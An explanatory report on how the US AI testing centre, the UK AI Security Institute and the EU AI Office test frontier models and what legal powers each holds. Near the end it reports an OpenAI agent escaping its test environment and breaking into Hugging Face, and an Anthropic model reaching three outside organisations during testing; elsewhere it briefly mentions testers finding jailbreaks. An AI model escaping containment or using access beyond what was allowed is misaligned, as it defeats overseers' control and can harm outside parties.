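Published figures for the centre's budget differ because only some include a temporary loan. ABC News gives $10 million a year, which matches the centre's regular appropriation from Congress. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. Their comparisons with the centre's British counterpart differ for the same reason. ABC News puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's, and Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of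 between $80 million and $90 million. Once the loan runs out, the centre's budget will return to $10 million unless Congress gives it more.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on new models, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's article. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the order, and the centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

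The centre still published some work during the pause. It completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared later that month. NIST also lists joint work with the UK AI Security Institute and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. ABC News's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

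Officials may have made an exception to the pause for Chinese open-weight models. That seems more likely than the simplest explanation, that the pause ended early, because the GLM-5.2 assessment came out before officials had finished the framework required by the June order, which was supposed to be the reason for the pause. Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and such reports reveal no American company's secrets. They also give attackers little new information, since attackers can download the models and test them themselves. The White House may also have approved reports one at a time. No written instruction is public, so the exact scope of the pause is unknown.

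Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, may have helped cause an exception. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The next model report was about a Chinese model, which fits his argument but does not show that the letter changed anyone's mind. Budd seems to have known that Cairncross and Kratsios were making the decision, since he addressed the letter to them and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre.

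The most important gap is in the results for American models. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government restricted it, and it tested GPT-5.6 before the government stopped objecting to the model's release. Neither set of results is public, even though the government limited the availability of both models. The centre's 21-page assessment of a Chinese model is public.

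By May, before the June pause, the centre had released no results from most of its more than 40 evaluations. But in late 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it published joint reports with its British counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before or around their release. Public reports on American models are therefore possible, at least when the developer agrees.

| Question | The June 2025 renaming | The September 2026 order | The June 2026 pause |
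|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The Commerce Secretary | The president | Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director |
| Who had to act? | The centre's staff | Federal agencies | The centre's staff |
| Under what authority? | The secretary's control of the department | The president's power to direct agencies | The administration's control of its own staff; no written instruction is public |
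| What was the penalty? | None for developers | None for developers | None for developers |
| Who could undo it? | Any later secretary | Any later president | The same officials or their superiors; Congress, by requiring publication |

### Management from the White House

In October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, which does not name the officials. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a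 White House office. The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Neither indicates that the centre has formally left NIST.

Kratsios and Cairncross have no statutory authority over NIST's staff. Their instructions to the centre have force only because Lutnick accepts them, or because the president could order him to. Lutnick made the invitation informally, and he or a later secretary could withdraw it just as informally if the president did not object.

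Supporters of the arrangement argue that the centre had little influence where it was. When officials debated what to do about Anthropic's models in June, the participants named in press reports came from the White House, the Treasury and the upper ranks of the Commerce Department. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic only after the export order. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. People who know what a model can do might then take part in the discussion before officials restrict it. Some supporters also hope for more money. The UK institute is a somewhat encouraging example. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thinks that such links have increased the institute's influence.

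Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry or its own politics. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Critics can point out that the White House was behind Burns's removal, and that Cairncross, who now helps manage the centre, was among the officials behind the pause in publication.

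The centre also faces a more specific conflict, because the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' source. Suppose they make a similar request next year, and the centre then finds that the model is no more dangerous than products already on sale. The centre's officials would have to tell the people who made the request that it had been unnecessary. It would be just as awkward if the White House had praised a company for its safety work and the centre then found the company's safeguards weak, because the finding would embarrass the officials who received it first.

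No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. The case for proximity to the White House rests partly on hope, since nobody has yet described a decision that the centre's experts improved by being closer. But distance from the White House did not protect the centre in April or June, so returning to the old arrangement would not make it independent. Proximity and independence are compatible in principle. Officials could consult the centre's experts before deciding on a model, then let them publish their results with dangerous details removed. Publication would make it much harder to misrepresent a finding, because developers and outside researchers could compare it with their own tests.

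Existing law offers only weak protection. The America COMPETES Act of 2007 required the White House science office, which Kratsios now leads, to write principles against suppressing or distorting the research of scientists at civilian agencies, but it does not require an agency to publish any particular report. Anyone can request an unpublished assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified information, trade secrets and many internal deliberations. An assessment of an unreleased model could contain all of these.

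Developers may also have concerns about the arrangement. They supplied models to NIST, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and it is not public whether their agreements let White House offices see the detailed results. A developer that objected could stop supplying models. It could also publish the centre's findings itself, as OpenAI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, though it would probably be more willing to do so after fixing the problem.

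## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has more money and staff than the US centre, and it already has the links to the head of government that some people want for the US centre, but it does not have more legal power. It cannot demand a model, order a developer to change one or stop a release, and the government has postponed the legislation that could give it these powers.

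### An office without a statute

The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to its official page, the institute started in the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

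Ministers set up the institute without an act of Parliament. They did not need one, because they can hire scientists, rent computers and sign contracts much as a private employer can, provided that Parliament votes the money. But they cannot compel anyone without legal authority. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), messengers acting on a secretary of state's warrant had searched the house of John Entick, a writer critical of the government, and taken his papers. The court held that the messengers were trespassers, because no law gave the minister power to issue the warrant. Officials who entered a developer's London office and copied an unreleased model would also lack legal authority.

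Ministers can also rename the institute, move it or close it without asking Parliament for a new law.

Some other British bodies have powers they could use to act on the institute's findings. If the institute found that a chatbot was leaking personal data, the Information Commissioner could investigate and fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. But if the institute found that a model gave real help with making a nerve agent, no British regulator would clearly have the power to keep that model off the market. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in British law on AI safety, along with the lack of any statutory power to obtain a model for testing.

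### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presented the change as a way to strengthen protection against crime and national security threats. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office. Kyle's letter about the change, UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, also mentions work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

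The clearest loss was research on bias. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Equality law still applied to biased AI systems, but the government's main testing team no longer focused on finding them.

Ministers kept the more speculative research. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also promised tests of models from any country, open or closed. The US centre's June 2025 mission list covered a narrower range of risks, limited to "demonstrable" ones.

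The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory. It argued that the government was turning towards military uses of advanced AI, even though weaknesses in these systems can threaten national security. This is a fair warning about how the government might use AI, but it does not show that the AI Security Institute's tests became worse.

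The institute had no legal powers before its name changed in early 2025, and the change gave it none. Developers could still refuse its tests.

### What developers did with the findings

Anthropic gave the institute Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June 2026. On 16 June, a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards, including some that could let a user get instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the model "regardless", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister did not dispute the findings and replied that the government had used the tests to advise British companies and regulators.

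Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak does not contradict the peer, because a jailbreak can work on some questions without working on most. But "regardless" may be unfair. Developers often patch a weakness and ask the testers to try again, so Anthropic could have fixed some of the weaknesses before the launch. Press reports connect the safeguards the company added later in June to Amazon's jailbreak and the talks in Washington, not to the British tests.

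The institute also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Transformer noted. OpenAI delayed that model, but at the White House's request.

An older case shows more clearly how findings led to repairs. In its 2025 post describing the American attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI wrote that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI addressed some with engineering fixes and others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its filters. British law did not require either company to act on the reports, so the response in all of these cases was voluntary.

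### Losing access to a model

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people in Britain feared Washington alone would now review the most advanced models.

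Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request. A senior official told Politico the reason was "because they're American companies", and said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

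On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He had reportedly lobbied for the reversal and was "very confident" about testing the latest models. But he was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, because Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

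According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs had already found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, despite what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. Those developers had made that decision themselves, but in 2026 a foreign government asked them to withhold access, and Britain had no legal right to insist on it.

### Influence without powers

A developer can benefit from having the institute test its models. Stan relays Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models. That funding lets it hire people who find flaws that a company's own staff have missed, and a developer that learns of a flaw before criminals do saves money and avoids embarrassment. The institute will probably get more money from the November 2026 budget, which put another £500 million into AI testing,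 cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not give the institute's share.

The institute's findings are also useful to people who have no control over the model. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, two ministers warned business leaders in an open letter that AI could now find software weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have issued joint guidance on preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. A hospital can follow this guidance whether or not the model's developer fixes anything. Such guidance helps less against misuse that the victim cannot block, such as a model explaining how to make a poison.

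The institute has unusually close links to the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. On 29 November 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this out to a Commons committee the next day and said that Britain was "drawing a line in the sand", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

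This is good evidence that the prime minister listens to the institute, but weaker evidence that the letter changed his policy. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also credited conversations with the AI companies and other leaders. The letter may have supported an announcement he had already decided to make.

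### Does it outperform the US centre?

Transformer argues that the British institute outperforms the US centre, citing mainly the two system cards that credit only the institute with findings. It also argues that the institute has more influence within the British government than the centre has within the US government.

Two system cards are a small sample, and system cards are a poor way to compare the two bodies because the developer decides what goes into them. The US centre can also test in classified settings, so it may not be allowed to publish some of its findings. The centre did find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the British institute's larger staff may explain much of the difference between the two.

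Whether the institute or the US centre has more influence depends on the measure. The institute has a clearer route to the prime minister than the US centre had to the White House in June, but neither office is known to have stopped a release. The US centre tested GPT-5.6 while the American government was deciding whether to drop its objections, whereas the British institute's findings on Fable had no visible effect on the launch date. When the two governments' interests conflicted in September, American officials got to see Mythos 5.1 and British officials did not.

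The institute has probably added more to public knowledge of advanced American models, but there is no proof that its testers are more skilled. A fair test would give both teams the same model, the same access to its safeguards and the same number of days, then compare the flaws they reported.

### The bill that has not come

Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November, Kyle said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers, but no such bill has appeared.

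The tone had changed by July 2025, when the junior minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. She answered that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). Under this approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. Narayan repeated the argument in April 2026 and said the institute's job was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

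The argument is reasonable for most AI systems, but it does not address the manifesto, which was about the few most powerful models. A model that can help with thousands of tasks has no single point of use, and criminals can misuse it without seeking a regulator's approval.

Pressure for a bill grew in September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that companies which build AI systems can pass liability on to the businesses that use them. The committee wanted AI legislation with obligations proportionate to risk. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Giving the institute a power to demand models would do little about these concerns by itself, since the institute stopped focusing on bias in 2025.

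In a letter to MPs on 23 September, Narayan wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) replied that this overstated the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain, and the institute mostly tests models trained elsewhere.

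On 20 November the government answered the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. He accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. He also mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, but acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI.

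An international agreement would not replace a British statute. G20 agreements are usually political promises, and even a treaty imposes no duties on companies under British law until Parliament legislates. If ministers waited for the summit and a bill then took a year to pass, the institute would have no new powers before late 2028.

| Question | A finding on Fable 5 | The 2025 renaming | The proposed Manchester Compact |
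|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The institute | The technology secretary | Nobody yet; G20 governments would agree it |
| Who had to act? | Nobody | The institute's staff | Probably governments, and only politically |
| Under what authority? | Anthropic's consent | Ministers' control of their department | The governments' consent |
| What was the penalty? | None | None for developers | None announced |
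| Who could undo it? | The institute could revise it | Any later minister | The governments that agreed it |

### Would powers cost the institute its access?

The business committee, which reported in November, argues for legislation because voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. It also argues that a government that answers to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, has his own concerns about accountability. In a letter of 7 September, he complained that the institute had taken almost two months to offer the committee a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

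A common objection to giving the institute enforcement powers is that developers cooperate because it cannot punish them. If a finding could lead to a ban, developers might stop offering the deeper access they now give voluntarily, and some of that access would be hard to specify in a statute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

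The worry is plausible, but it is weaker since September, when the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though it had no powers. A statute could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. Parliament could reduce the conflict by giving any power to ban a model to a separate regulator, so that the institute's scientists would not be punishing the people they work with every day. Britain has no direct evidence on how developers would react, though the EU's new powers to demand access may soon provide some.

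A bigger difficulty is that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then keep its newest models out of the country. Britain would lose the benefits of those models, while attackers abroad could still use them against British targets.

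American law could also forbid what a British statute required. Most of the institute's testers presumably counted as foreign nationals under the June export order. If Britain had demanded Fable and Mythos while the order was in force, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law or the other's. The September request was not binding, so a British legal duty would have given the companies a good reason to decline it, although Washington could have responded with another order.

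A more modest reform would be to require developers to respond to the institute's findings. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. The recipient of a recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigators what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing. If the same rule had applied to the institute's findings on Fable, Anthropic could still have released the model on 9 June, but it would have had to explain by early September which weaknesses it had fixed and why it had accepted the rest.

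## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

British ministers have no law that would make a developer respond to the institute's findings, but the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine companies that break them. Much of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. A developer may refuse to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the act.

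### The duties and the code

A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Fable 5, can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Article 53 of the act covers all such models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

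| Part of the act | Whom it covers | What it requires | Matching chapters of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content | Transparency and Copyright (the summary has its own template) |
| Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Testing, including adversarial testing; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; cybersecurity | Safety and Security |

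The European Commission's *Article 53* includes an exception for open models. A developer that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its weights is exempt from the first two items in the Article 53 row. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must encourage codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote this one, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It was published by the Commission on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

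Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer to report a serious incident "without undue delay", and the code adds specific deadlines. A signatory promises a first report within five days if the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that has not signed could report such a breach after eight days and argue that this was still without undue delay. It might be right, but it would depend on the Commission agreeing.

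### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names on the first list. No large developer appears to have left since, so the companies no longer listed are probably smaller firms.

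xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign at all, and still had not signed when Soares wrote *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) in July. Meta had argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models the US centre tested, are not on the list either.

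A developer that does not sign the code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55, but it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do this only for transparency and copyright, while Meta has to do it for every duty that applies to its models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies do this through a gap analysis comparing their own measures with those in the code. Meta could, for example, use a different method of testing for cyber risks and explain why it works at least as well.

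### How a harmonised standard differs from the code

Article 40 offers developers stronger protection than the code does. The Commission asks European standards organisations, mainly the private associations CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. If it accepts the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Article 53, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, applies this rule to general-purpose models.

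If a harmonised standard described how to run adversarial tests and a developer followed it, the Commission would have to treat the testing duty as met unless it could show that the developer had not in fact followed the standard or that the tests still fell short of the act. A developer that followed the code could only offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, which the Commission could find insufficient without having to rebut a presumption.

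The difference may be small in practice as long as the Commission considers the code adequate. But developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published, and no such standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet.

The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The stone had to meet an Irish standard that reproduced a European harmonised one, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European text. The Irish court first had to ask whether the Court of Justice had jurisdiction, because a private body had written the standard and the Court of Justice interprets only EU law.

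The Court held that it could. CEN had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it and supervised the process. Publication in the Official Journal then gave the standard legal effects, because products that met it were presumed to meet the legal requirements and could circulate freely in the EU. The standard remained voluntary, since a manufacturer could still prove by other means that its product met those requirements.

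In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit groups access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission had refused partly to protect the copyright of the standards organisations, which sell these texts. The Court held that because the standards were part of EU law, people had an overriding interest in being able to read them and check what the law required.

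Anyone can download the code of practice for free, so access is not a problem. It is less clear whether the Court would treat the code as EU law. The AI Office organised the drafting and the Commission assessed the result, which resembles the supervision in *James Elliott*. But following the code creates no presumption of conformity. Article 56 lets the Commission give a code "general validity" in the EU through a formal legal act. The Commission does not appear to have done this, but doing so would considerably strengthen the argument for treating the code as EU law.

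### The AI Office's powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The Commission's consolidated text sets them out in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*. They form a rough sequence:

1. **Request information.** The Commission can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer "shall supply" the information.
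2. **Evaluate the model.** If the information is not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do it. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. It must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can demand access through an API (a connection for other software) or other technical means, including source code.
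3. **Request measures.** The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the developer.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the first three steps. It does not have to take every step in order. For example, it can fine a developer that ignores the first request.

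The third step gives evaluation findings a legal effect that those of the American and British institutes lack. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Although the article calls this a "request", the Commission could fine a developer that ignored it, whereas a developer could ignore a similar finding from the UK institute without legal penalty.

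Under Article 93, if a developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. Anthropic made somewhat similar commitments to the US Commerce Department in June 2026, but the only stated consequence of breaking them was that the export controls might return.

### A fine for ignoring a request

Suppose a developer had a worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year. The Commission asks for its safety test records within four weeks, and the developer does not answer. The maximum fine is

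3% × €20 billion = €600 million

Since this is more than €15 million, the percentage sets the limit. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

The Commission could fine the developer without finding that its model was dangerous, but it would have to find that the developer had acted intentionally or negligently. It would send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and length of the failure, so a developer that left one letter unanswered would be unlikely to be fined €600 million. The developer could then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

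A developer would face the same maximum fine for leaving its worst results out of an answer, refusing access to its model, or breaking Article 55 itself. Staying silent is therefore a poor way to hide a violation, particularly because the AI Office can respond by demanding access to the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, has to ask a court to enforce its demands for information.

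The AI Office's first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for declining to answer one. A developer might argue in its defence that the same applies under the AI Act. The Act's wording is against this argument, because Article 101 makes no such distinction and expressly covers a failure to comply with an Article 91 request.

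| Question | The code | A harmonised standard | A request for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | Independent experts, with the AI Office's support | A standards organisation, at the Commission's request | The Commission |
| Who had to act? | Nobody; signatories choose to commit themselves | Nobody | The developer that receives it |
| Under what authority? | Article 56 | Article 40 | Article 91 |
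| What was the penalty? | None for refusing to sign; fines for breaking the act | The same | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Who could undo it? | The Commission could stop treating it as adequate | The Commission, by withdrawing the reference | The Commission, or the EU's courts |

### What applies now, and what lawmakers delayed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In the meantime, EU lawmakers amended the act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, but not the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

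| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Labels for deepfakes, and notices that a user is talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
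| High-risk AI systems in sensitive areas | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The European Commission gives the postponed dates and the date of the new bans in its press release. Older models have two more years to comply, so a developer could still sell a model from July 2025 without meeting the new duties, while GPT-5.6 has to meet them now.

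The AI Office also enforces the act's rules for AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it. National authorities supervise most other systems.

### The first uses of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called them the first use of the new powers and said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reports more than 30 recipients. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

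Most attention has since gone to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could even recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

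In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, states that the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists what the Commission had asked by late November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

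On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore used Article 91, but there is no public sign that it has evaluated a model under Article 92, requested measures under Article 93 or fined a developer.

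### Do the rules reach a test that goes wrong?

Both breaches happened during testing, and the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers disputed the act's reach in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

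The exemption is a serious obstacle for the Commission, but the Commission has a reasonable counterargument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release fell outside the act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

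The outcome may depend on which models the developer was testing. The exemption would be hard to invoke for a model already on sale in the EU. If the developer was testing a prototype that it never released, it could argue that the prototype was not yet a general-purpose model under the act's definition, which excludes models used for research before they reach the market. No court has ruled on either point.

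### Is the code compulsory in practice?

Critics of the code argue that companies cannot really refuse it, because refusal brings extra work and closer supervision. The Commission encouraged this view in the summer of 2025 by saying that companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny (Euronews, 2025). Those that signed would have "streamlined compliance", according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account the commitments a developer has made under a code, which probably helps signatories that kept them.

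Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, interprets the first requests to mean that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". But the act requires developers to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters. If the office does measure every developer against the chapters, the code is setting the standard even for companies that rejected it, which supports the critics.

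The Commission replies that the code is a voluntary tool that reduces paperwork and gives signatories more legal certainty. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes a passage saying the code is meant to help developers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The AI Office may also scrutinize companies that did not sign more closely simply because it knows less about how they handle risk and has to ask.

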